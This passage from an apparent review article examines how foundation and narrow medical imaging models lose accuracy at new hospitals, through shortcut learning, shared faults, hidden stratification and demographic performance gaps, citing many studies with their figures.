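nnFoundation's Dice score fell by 0.10 on average, but the drop varied so much between tests that a hospital expecting the average would often be wrong. The drop was 0.028 for the pancreas on MRI, 0.049 and 0.057 in the two heart tests that used M&Ms, 0.093 when a brain tumour model was tested on scans from Africa, 0.146 between two collections of spine scans, and 0.205 for bladder cancer. The drop for bladder cancer left a score of 0.532, which is too low for most purposes. The drops for nnU-Net were also uneven, at 0.044 for the pancreas and 0.138 for whole-heart scans.

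To compare models that start from different levels, Harsy and colleagues divided each external score by the internal one. Across the seven pairs, this ratio varied with a standard deviation of 0.083 for nnFoundation and 0.102 for nnU-Net. The standard deviation was also 0.083 when the team trained nnFoundation's own network without pretraining. The foundation model's small apparent advantage in predictability therefore does not seem to come from pretraining, which raised the network's average external score from 0.704 to 0.749 but did not make its losses any more even.

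The seven earlier foundation models were all less consistent than nnU-Net, with standard deviations from 0.122 to 0.213. One of them, CURIA, had the highest score of any model on the external M&Ms scans, at 0.836, but scored only 0.648 on external whole-heart scans, where nnU-Net scored 0.753. Seven pairs are too few to rank models by consistency with much confidence, but these results don't suggest that broad pretraining makes a foundation model's performance losses more uniform.

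Hospitals that can train a model on their own images avoid part of the problem. Harsy and colleagues sent nnFoundation to partner institutions, which trained and tested it on 28 of their own datasets. With all the local training data, the pretrained model scored 0.011 higher on average than the same network trained from scratch. The gain rose to 0.042 with only a tenth of the labelled data. For the oesophagus, however, the pretrained model scored 0.031 lower with the full data.

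### When the result depends on the user

Some generalist models need input from the user. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (Qin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes SonoBase, which outlines whatever structure the user marks with a click or a box. SonoBase is a single model trained on 46 ultrasound datasets covering many organs. The team measured its accuracy by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the total area the two cover. This measure is stricter than the Dice score, and an intersection over union of 50% corresponds to a Dice score of 0.67.

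On eight internal test sets, SonoBase averaged 78.4% when a user supplied a box and 74.4% when the user supplied one click. Separate nnU-Nets for each dataset averaged 76.3% without user input. On seven external sets, SonoBase averaged 79.8% with a box and 64.5% with a click. The external sets show different organs from the internal ones, so the slightly higher box score doesn't mean that the model works better at new hospitals. The nnU-Nets weren't tested on the external sets, so we can't tell whether the narrow models' scores would have fallen more.

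With one click, external results ranged from 41.1% for the cervix in images from China to 81.1% for breast tumours in images from Brazil. SonoBase scored 61.0% with a click and 87.9% with a box on kidney images from nine scanner models. A hospital therefore needs to know how carefully its staff will mark the images, as well as which scanners they use, to forecast how well SonoBase will work.

One of the external sets came from Sierra Leone and Tanzania, where operators with an hour of training used handheld probes to scan pregnant women. SonoBase's measurements of the fetal abdomen were off by 18.9 mm on average, even when it was given a box. Much of this error was systematic, because SonoBase's outlines ran about 3.5% inside the experts' outlines. A simple linear correction reduced the average error to 13.9 mm, compared with 10.8 mm for the best model trained on images from the same project.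 Systematic errors are fairly easy to correct once a hospital has some labelled images from which to estimate the correction.

Qin and colleagues also looked at 1,324 cases in which at least one of two rival foundation models had found almost nothing. SonoBase produced a usable outline in 81% of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, because selecting cases where one model failed favours any other model that fails on different images.

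### Gemini on a specialist's worst cases

The same problem affects *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* (Zhang, Chen and Zhou, 2025), which compares narrow models with Gemini, a general-purpose multimodal model. The researchers asked Gemini's image generator to draw outlines zero-shot, from a one-sentence instruction. For each of three tasks, they ran a narrow model on the whole test set, then compared it with Gemini on the 5% of images where the narrow model had done best and the 5% where it had done worst.

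| Dice score (%) | Narrow model, its best 5% | Gemini, same images | Narrow model, its worst 5% | Gemini, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 97.4 | 87.7 | 4.3 | 23.6 |
| Breast tumours | 95.2 | 70.5 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| Retinal blood vessels | 91.5 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 28.3 |

The team concludes that Gemini is more robust on hard images of polyps and breast tumours. But a narrow model that scores 4.3% on its worst images could hardly do worse, so even a mediocre second model would probably beat it on them. If the team had instead picked the images on which Gemini did worst, the narrow models might have looked more robust. The results for blood vessels are more informative, because Gemini scored less than half as much as the narrow model even on images chosen because the narrow model did badly on them.

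Gemini's outlines, which scored 21% to 24%, are also too inaccurate to replace the failed ones. They may still be useful as a warning, because staff could check an image themselves when Gemini and the narrow model disagree widely. Testing that idea would require results for the other 90% of images, to see how often they disagree when the narrow model is right.

### Unfamiliar types of image

A hospital may also want to use a model on a type of image that was rare or absent in its training data. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether medical pretraining helps here. Its "specialists" are medical vision-language models, and its "generalists" are models trained mainly on text and images from the web. It does not test any narrow tools.

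The unfamiliar images included retinal images taken with a scanning laser, which few medical models have seen in training. Zhong and colleagues first gave both the general and the medical models some further training on each new type of image. The general models then did slightly better, by an average of 0.05 in AUC for diagnosis (95% CI −0.01 to 0.11) and 0.06 in accuracy for answering questions about images (95% CI 0.00 to 0.11). Without the extra training, the medical models were better at answering questions, by an average of 0.07 across the tasks.

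Medical pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will adapt well to a new kind of image, and results varied a lot within each group. On one set of retinal photographs, the best of the adapted medical models had an AUC of 0.81 and the second best had 0.67. These experiments provide little evidence about how a model performs when moved between hospitals that use the same type of image, because the benchmark did not separate differences in scanner, patient population, disease frequency or labelling.

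### Narrow tools after release

Narrow tools have a longer record at new hospitals, and much of it is discouraging. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on external images. Accuracy was lower than on internal images for 81% of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for about half of the 86 and at least 0.10 for about a quarter. Knowing only that an algorithm was moving to a new hospital, someone could have predicted that it would get worse, but not whether the loss would be trivial or serious.

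In one breast screening study, the mammography equipment made a narrow tool perform worse. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial tool on three years of past mammograms from a British screening programme. At a threshold set in advance, the tool would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the programme had recalled. Resetting the threshold with local images lowered the tool's rate to 13.0%.

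The recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. The tool had not changed, and the women coming for screening had not changed in any way that would explain the increase. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, the tool would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the screening programme had found.

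A hospital using such a tool would notice a tripling of recalls within days, even without knowing which women had cancer. A shift in the opposite direction would be more dangerous, because the tool would recall fewer women and the missed cancers might not be discovered for years. An adapted foundation model that compares a score with a fixed threshold could fail in the same way.

Hospitals can watch for such changes by tracking a tool's accuracy or by checking whether the incoming images have changed. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared these approaches on chest X-rays, including films from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that accuracy alone was a poor indicator of whether the data had changed, and that the performance of methods for detecting changes in the images depended heavily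 on how many images were available. Even if such a method clearly detected a change, the hospital would still have to work out whether the change had made the tool less accurate. Kutlusan and Li's experiments, in which image distance did not predict difficulty, suggest that this would require newly labelled images.

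## Errors shared by every task built on one model

A model may lose accuracy at a new hospital because it has learned a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. A shortcut in a narrow tool affects one task, but if a foundation model learns the same shortcut, every tool built on it could inherit the shortcut and fail for the same reason.

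### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In radiology's classic example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to screen chest X-rays for pneumonia (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*). Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

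A network trained to detect pneumonia on NIH and Mount Sinai films had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those two sources and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The 0.931 is less impressive than it looks because, across the two training sources, 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the films without it came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using anything in the image, gave an AUC of 0.861. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell the sources apart correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films.

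The pneumonia network could therefore have used the hospital as a cue. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new films from its own sources. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network did better on new films from those sources, but not on films from Indiana. It had apparently learned to give higher scores to films from the hospital with more pneumonia.

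Developers can sometimes remove a known shortcut from a narrow tool. Very ill patients often can't stand for the usual back-to-front chest X-ray, so staff take it from front to back. The direction of the beam can therefore be a clue to disease. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that was trained not to use this direction and did better at outside hospitals than a standard classifier.

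Other known shortcuts include chest drains, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and surgeons' pen marks on skin. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also use cues people can't easily see, which makes those shortcuts much harder to anticipate.

### How a shortcut spreads

Pretraining without labels encourages a network to capture whatever distinguishes one image from another, including the scanner that produced it. The embeddings then contain information about both the hospital and the disease. If a developer trains a cancer classifier on these embeddings, and most of the cancers in the labelled examples come from one hospital, the classifier can lower its training error by using the hospital information. A second company building a different tool on the same embeddings could run into the same problem without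 knowing that the first company had it.

*The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) quotes an early warning, made by Bommasani and colleagues in 2021, that a foundation model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". Tools built on the same model won't necessarily make the same errors, so the warning is too strong if it means that they will. For example, if a second developer's cancer cases were spread evenly across hospitals, knowing the hospital would do little to help its classifier detect cancer. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, makes the related point that a tool doesn't necessarily rely on the hospital just because the hospital can be read from the model's embeddings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that developers could block an unwanted behaviour each time they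 adapt a model. But it adds that such weaknesses are hard to predict, because pretraining isn't aimed at any particular task and the resulting model is hard to interpret.

### The robustness index

Most of the evidence on shared shortcuts comes from pathology, where doctors examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, so their images differ even when the disease is the same. Pathology foundation models learn from small patches of these scans.

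In an early test of ten such models, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found the 50 patches whose embeddings were closest to each patch's own. They then calculated a robustness index:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 come from its centre, the index is 0.75. An index above 1 means that neighbours match in cancer type more often than in centre. Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, at 1.2.

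The index depends partly on how many cancer types and centres are in the test, so a value of 1 isn't a natural boundary between safe and unsafe models. With four equally common cancer types and eight equally common centres, random embeddings would have an index of about 2, because a quarter of the neighbours would match in type and an eighth in centre. The index is more useful for comparing models on the same images.

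De Jong and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to predict either the cancer type or the centre. With one version of Virchow2, the model with the best index, the classifiers identified the centre correctly for 96% of patches and the cancer type for 79%.

To see whether this caused errors, the team labelled each patch by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours. The wrong votes came disproportionately from images of other cancer types from the same centre, which the team calls same-center confounders. The patches that these confounders most often caused to be mislabelled were also the ones that a trained classifier most often got wrong. This suggests that training doesn't remove the problem, although a classifier could in principle learn to ignore the parts of the embedding that encode the centre. Some of those patches may also be hard to classify by any method.

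### Twenty models and a hidden minority of patches

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended this work to 20 models with a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its robustness index uses only the neighbours that help to separate the two influences. If *A* is the number of neighbours with the same biology from a different centre, and *B* the number with different biology from the same centre, then

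index = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

This version runs from 0 to 1, so its values can't be compared with those from January 2025. The 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with low scores also tended to do worse when Kömen and colleagues used them for diagnosis or to search for similar cases. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, reports that a patch's hospital could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

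Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, object that this index leaves out many patches. On lymph-node images from a collection called Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of patches had any informative neighbours, depending on the model, so the index compared models on different patches. Their alternative gives every patch a score. Let *d*₁ be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other centres, and *d*₂ the average distance to the five nearest with different biology from the same centre:

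margin = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

A negative margin means the centre influences where the patch lies more than the biology does. Thirteen of 20 pathology models had a positive median margin on Camelyon, but every model had some patches with negative margins. The share of patches with margins at or below zero was 13% for Virchow2 and 99% for Hibou-L. A model with a good average score can therefore still be vulnerable on a minority of patches.

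The margin also helps to forecast which foundation models will lose more accuracy when centre and diagnosis are linked in the training data. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened this link. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations across three datasets of 0.88 to 0.93 for test patches from familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 for those from unfamiliar centres. The models also ranked similarly across the three datasets. A developer could use these measurements to choose a foundation model before building anything on it, although they don't forecast the error rate of a finished tool.

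Grisi and colleagues also tested a version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on everyday photographs. The centre could be identified from its embeddings with 91% accuracy, close to the 91% to 100% range for the pathology models. A model can therefore pick up visible differences between centres' images without pathology pretraining, and a narrow tool trained on images from several centres could learn them too. None of these comparisons shows that pathology foundation models are more prone to shortcuts than narrow tools, because they include only foundation models.

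### When a readable cue does little harm

Similar problems can occur within a single hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven foundation models on prostate biopsies, using one slide from each of nine patients. The models graded how abnormal the glands looked, which affects whether a patient needs treatment. They were right 72% to 80% of the time when using the nearest labelled patches from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% when using patches from the other eight slides, a loss of 20 to 27 percentage points per model.

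Classifiers could also identify which slide a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. All nine slides came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, so this experiment compares specimens, not hospitals. Some of the loss may also come from real differences between the patients' cancers, which nine slides can't represent well.

Slides were easiest to identify from the embeddings of HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue, but HistoEncoder was also the most accurate on new slides. Slides were harder to identify from Virchow2's embeddings, and Virchow2 tied for the lowest accuracy on new slides. A hospital that chose a model only because its embeddings contained little irrelevant information could therefore end up with worse diagnoses.

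Tests that deliberately vary the staining have been more reassuring. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that several foundation models performed fairly well despite changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with different staining. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* examined models that look for a genetic feature of bowel cancer. Weak staining tended to reduce accuracy modestly, but it increased accuracy for some models. A laboratory that changes its stain therefore can't assume all models will respond the same way.

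### Ten tools and a new scanner

Suppose a hospital uses ten imaging tools, each with a 5% chance of failing when the hospital buys a new scanner. If the tools fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten tools instead share one model, and only a fault in that model can make them fail, there is a 5% chance that they all fail together and a 95% chance that none do.

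| | Ten independent tools | Ten tools with one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | almost zero | 5% |

The average number of failures is the same, but the consequences differ. The hospital might easily find a radiologist to cover for one failed tool, but not for ten. If the tools are independent, however, the hospital is eight times as likely to have at least one failure.

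Real tools probably fall between these extremes. If a shared fault has a 2% chance of making all ten tools fail, and each tool also has a 3.1% chance of failing independently, each tool's overall risk is still about 5%. The chance of at least one failure is then 28%, and the chance that all ten fail is 2%.

Narrow tools aren't fully independent either, because companies may train them on the same public images. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studies whether automated systems with common components fail the same people, and finds that sharing training data appears to make this more likely. It also warns of failures across a whole field if nearly every system depends on a few foundation models.

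### Thirty-four language models

There is little direct evidence on how often different medical AI systems make the same mistake. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test, in which 34 language models, some general-purpose and some adapted for medicine, answered 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. The questions contained only text, so the study doesn't show how the models would behave on images.

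On average, 74% of the models answered a question correctly without help, but the most common answer was wrong on 16 questions. It would almost never have been wrong if each model had independently had a 74% chance of answering each question correctly. The models' errors were therefore strongly correlated, even though many of the models came from different companies. This was probably largely because some questions were harder than others. But the models rarely reached a strong consensus on a wrong answer. There was only one question on which at least 80% of them agreed and fewer than 40% were right.

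For each question, Farajiamiri and colleagues then gave all the models the same report, which contained relevant material from a radiology reference collection. The average share of models answering correctly rose to 81%, but the majority answer was wrong on 20 questions, up from 16, and there was a strong consensus on a wrong answer on three, up from one. On at least one question, the share of correct models fell by 79 percentage points.

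This supports the idea that a shared component can improve average accuracy while making some failures more widespread. The evidence is weak on how often that happens, since a change from one question to three could easily be chance. The shared component was also a written report, not an image model, so the language models could in principle disregard it.

### Finding and repairing a shared fault

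A failure that affects ten tools should be easier to notice than one that affects a single tool. If all ten start to flag far more patients on the day a new scanner arrives, staff have an obvious reason to suspect the change of scanner. Missed disease would still be hard to spot, as with the mammography tool. Comparing two tools is less useful when both depend on the same model, because both may give the same wrong answer. Hospitals may not know that two products from different companies share a foundation model.

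A team that finds a hospital shortcut in a foundation model can warn every developer who uses that model, which is a real advantage over specialist tools. Finding the same fault in one company's pneumonia tool would tell the team little about another company's fracture tool, which it would have to test separately. PathoROB shows that searching for shared faults is practical, since it tested 20 models on the same images. But the search works only for faults that someone has thought of. Grisi and colleagues' margin, for example, requires a label for each possible source of error, such as the medical centre, and can't reveal a cue that nobody has labelled.

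A shared fault may also be easier to repair. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) gave ten pathology foundation models further training, without disease labels, to make them less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. Every model improved, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The team also tested one model, Phikon-v2, on image patches from five medical centres that they had not used in the training. The model grouped these patches mainly by centre before the training and mainly by whether they contained cancer afterwards.

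The repair usually improved the models on other tasks too. All ten improved on average in a set of slide-level tests that included tumour grading and predicting survival. Nine improved at predicting gene activity. In a third set of tests, eight ranked better overall and one got slightly worse. The team's claim of "no observed trade-off" therefore holds for the overall results but not for every test.

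The index for Phikon, an older model, rose only to 0.63, and on the Camelyon images it was still 0.24. Filiot and colleagues tested only models that take images alone, so the method may not work as well for medical vision-language models. They also note that the index doesn't directly measure whether a finished tool will work in a new laboratory. Other repairs have had partial success. Kömen and colleagues reduced errors, but could not eliminate them, by standardising stain colours and correcting the embeddings without retraining the foundation model. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small add-on that left fewer signs of which dataset an image came from.

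De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely remove the influence of the medical centre afterwards, because centres treat different patients and some of those differences are medically relevant. A correction that removes all differences between a cancer hospital and a general clinic could also remove information about cancer. Filiot and colleagues' results suggest that this loss is often small, but developers would still need to check it for each task.

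Repairing a foundation model also doesn't repair the tools already built on it. The repaired model produces different embeddings, so a classifier trained on the old ones may no longer work. Each developer would have to retrain the classifier, reset its threshold and test the tool again. Until then, hospitals would still be using the faulty version.

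## Whether errors cluster in recognisable groups of patients

Errors are systematic if they concentrate in a describable group of cases, such as patients with a certain implant. An overall score often hides such errors because it averages over all cases, so a small group has little effect on it.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a narrow model that caught 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. When a radiologist on the team sorted the fractures by type, the model's sensitivity was only 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones. These were 6% of the fractures but about a third of the ones it missed. If it had missed all 38, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%. A label such as "hip fracture" covers cases that look different and matter differently to patients, so a model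 can do badly on one type without anyone noticing, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The most worrying example was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can collapse it. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain. A narrow model for chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Since 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose condition a doctor had already found and treated.

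The radiologist discovered this by looking through the model's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which grouped images by the network's internal features and compared the groups' error rates. In the group with few errors, 84% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. The method did not split a collection of bone X-rays usefully. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such methods can fail because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation between images, so the features may not reveal the group. Comparing results by recorded attributes, such as age or sex, can't reveal a group defined by an attribute that nobody recorded.

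Some generalist models have the same weakness with drains. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six medical vision-language models zero-shot. Five of them detected pneumothorax better when the patients had drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, is not reassuring, because it detected pneumothorax no better than chance in the team's main test. A reader of the 2019 paper could have predicted this result, so what doctors learn about a narrow tool's errors can sometimes help them predict a generalist model's.

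### Bowel injury on trauma CT

*Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) directly compared how well generalist and narrow models detect bowel injuries on CT scans of patients with abdominal trauma. These injuries are rare, affecting 71 of the 3,147 patients in the training data (2.3%), but a late diagnosis makes death more likely.

The two generalist models were MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, and RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. The team used MedCLIP zero-shot, counting an injury as present if at least four of five text prompts indicated one. They adapted RAD-DINO by training a small classifier on its embeddings. The three narrow models were a convolutional network (CNN), a transformer and an ensemble by Team Oxygen that had won a competition on the same data.

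The test set had 100 patients, 42 of them with a bowel injury. The other 58 had an injury to the liver, spleen or kidney. The team also ran the models on 50 patients with no abdominal disease.

| Model | Kind | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity, no abdominal disease | Specificity, other organ injured | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | Medical vision-language | 0.64 | 90.5% | 84.0% | 32.8% | 51.2 |
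| RAD-DINO | Adapted foundation | 0.68 | 78.6% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0 |
| CNN | Narrow | 0.64 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 55.2% | 40.8 |
| Transformer | Narrow | 0.58 | 42.9% | 100% | 75.9% | 24.1 |
| Team Oxygen | Narrow | 0.64 | 40.5% | 100% | 87.9% | 12.1 |

All five models raised more false alarms for bowel injury when another organ was injured, and the generalist models' specificity fell the most. Nobody in either comparison group had a bowel injury, so the rarity of that injury can't explain the fall.

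Raythatha and colleagues attribute this to what they call organ confusion. They argue that pretraining on varied images makes a model sensitive to signs that something is wrong, such as free fluid or disrupted tissue, but that without enough training on the specific task, the model can't identify the affected organ. A torn liver can leave fluid in the abdomen, as a bowel injury can, so the model reports a bowel injury. In one of their examples, both generalist models made this error for a patient with an injured liver and an intact bowel.

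These false alarms would far outnumber the correct ones in practice. Suppose 10,000 trauma patients have a scan and 230 (2.3%) have a bowel injury.

| | MedCLIP | Team Oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries found, out of 230 | 208 | 93 |
| False alarms | 6,565 | 1,182 |
| Positive predictive value | 3% | 7% |

The table assumes that every patient without a bowel injury has another injured organ, as in the test set. If half of those patients had no abdominal disease, the positive predictive values would rise to about 5% and 14%. Raythatha and colleagues suggest that their generalist models could help rule out bowel injury. In this example, MedCLIP would clear only about a third of patients, and 99.3% of those cleared would have no bowel injury, compared with 97.7% of all patients.

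### Generalist training or a lower threshold?

The study provides much weaker evidence that generalist models are more prone to organ confusion than narrow ones. None of the models was good at telling a bowel injury from an injury to another organ. Their AUCs are all close to 0.6, and the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.57 to 0.79 for RAD-DINO and 0.46 to 0.70 for the transformer).

They differed much more in how readily they reported an injury. The five models rank in the same order by sensitivity as by how far their specificity fell. Lower thresholds could explain this, because they lead to more false alarms on scans that look abnormal for other reasons. Youden's index, which combines sensitivity and specificity, was almost the same for RAD-DINO, the CNN and Team Oxygen, at 0.28 to 0.29, so much of the difference between these three could come from their thresholds. Testing this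 would require setting every model to the same sensitivity and then comparing false alarms.

The closest available comparison is between RAD-DINO and the CNN, which had sensitivities of 79% and 74%. RAD-DINO's specificity fell by 9 percentage points more than the CNN's, but that difference comes from only five patients across the two groups.

The 50 patients without abdominal disease also came from the training data. The four models trained on those data may have done unusually well on these patients, which would exaggerate the fall in specificity for RAD-DINO and the narrow models. MedCLIP was not trained on the data, so its fall is not exaggerated in this way. However, MedCLIP flagged patients based on the highest-scoring slice of the scan, so a single misleading slice could cause a false alarm. Both generalist models were trained mainly on chest images, and a generalist model pretrained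 on abdominal CT might do better.

Even if the generalist models are worse, their false alarms are easy to describe. Across both groups without bowel injury, all 29 of RAD-DINO's false alarms and 39 of MedCLIP's 47 were in patients with another injured organ. A radiologist could therefore distrust any alarm when the liver, spleen or kidney is injured. This rule is short, and applying it doesn't require knowing whether the bowel is injured. Workers in Bansal and colleagues' game learned rules of this kind. But the rule would mean distrusting alarms in most patients with blunt abdominal trauma, since Raythatha and colleagues note that most of them have such injuries.

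Team Oxygen, the narrow ensemble, made fewer errors on the test set than MedCLIP (32 compared with 43), but 25 of the 32 were missed bowel injuries. The study doesn't identify a group of patients in whom those misses were concentrated, so a hospital would know less about when to distrust the ensemble than about when to distrust the generalist models. A closer look at the missed cases might reveal a pattern. The generalist models' false alarms became predictable only because someone had compared the two groups of patients.

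### Findings that models leave out

In other tests, generalist models have mostly made the opposite mistake and missed disease. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a 2026 study in which Mizuho Nishio and colleagues tested six vision-language models, some medical and some general-purpose, on 247 chest X-rays. Of these X-rays, 154 showed a lung nodule, a small spot that can be an early cancer. The team asked five of the models for a concise report, without mentioning nodules in the request, and gave the sixth no prompt.

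The models found between 0.6% and 27.3% of the nodules. LLaVA-Rad, a medical model, found the most, but it also reported nodules on 29% of the films without one, so its reports contained essentially no information about whether a nodule was present. MedGemma never reported a nodule on a film without one, but it found only 8 of the 154 nodules. Of the films on which it reported no nodule, 39% had none, barely more than the 38% among all films.

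A hospital could predict from these results that such reports will miss most nodules. But it can't send the films with nodules to a radiologist without first finding them, which is the same difficulty as with DINOv2 and small polyps. The preprint *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs* reports that the models found obvious nodules most often and subtle ones less often, so they helped least where a radiologist would be most likely to need help. The study did not test a narrow nodule detector on the same films. Several of the models were also small, and a prompt that asked about nodules might have worked better.

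Similar problems occur with other diseases. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2 on more than 10,000 chest X-rays. The models rarely reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there but missed many real ones, whatever the size. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, vision-language models caught 69% to 87% of enlarged hearts on emergency X-rays but only 2% to 20% of cases of emphysema, a form of lung damage. The models also differed greatly from one another, with AIRead catching 78% of lung opacities and Lingshu 16%. The findings one model tends to miss may therefore be a poor guide to what another will miss.

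*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* classifies errors by what went wrong in the model's answer. Its first version, from September 2025, has 50 difficult cases, each with a single image. Radiologists were right 83% of the time and trainees 45%. GPT-5 was the best of the five general-purpose models, at 30%, but all five are now old. The taxonomy has three main categories:

| Category | Errors | Example from GPT-5 |
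|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Missing a finding, reporting one that isn't there, or putting it in the wrong place | Missed a swelling at the end of a ureter and reported cysts in normal kidneys |
| Interpretive | Linking a finding to the wrong disease, or settling on a diagnosis too early | Saw a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a separated joint above it |
| Communication | Reaching a conclusion that contradicts the described findings | Described overinflated lungs, then called the X-ray normal |

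The taxonomy also lists four biases that may contribute to these errors, such as favouring familiar diagnoses. GPT-5 tended to interpret chest images of rarer conditions, including malformed blood vessels, as common emergencies such as pneumonia. This is the closest the taxonomy comes to describing a group of patients, but a hospital would again need to know the diagnosis to identify them. The categories are more useful to someone checking a finished report, who can spot a contradiction between findings and conclusion in the text but would need the image to discover a missed finding. The taxonomy doesn't give the frequency of each type of error, and it draws on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

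### Sex, age and race

Hospitals usually record patients' sex and age, and some record race, so errors that cluster in these groups should be among the easiest to find. An early comparison suggested that generalist models had larger performance gaps between such groups. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained three classifiers on top of a chest X-ray foundation model and compared them with a narrow network trained on the same labelled images. The foundation-based classifiers were less accurate overall and had larger gaps by sex and race. For detecting fluid around the lungs, for example, their Youden's index was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than their average across groups.

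The comparison favoured the narrow network in one respect, because its developers had trained the whole network on images from the test hospital, whereas Glocker and colleagues could not change the foundation model's own parameters. The foundation model's larger gaps could have come from its pretraining or from keeping those parameters fixed.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that the choice of pretrained model matters. The study built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine pretrained networks, which included foundation models and a DenseNet-121 trained with disease labels. None of the classifiers had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either of the two US hospitals that had recorded patients' race. But at one hospital, 107 classifiers had significantly different false alarm rates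 between racial groups, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 films without the finding. At the other, 54 did, with a median gap of 6.

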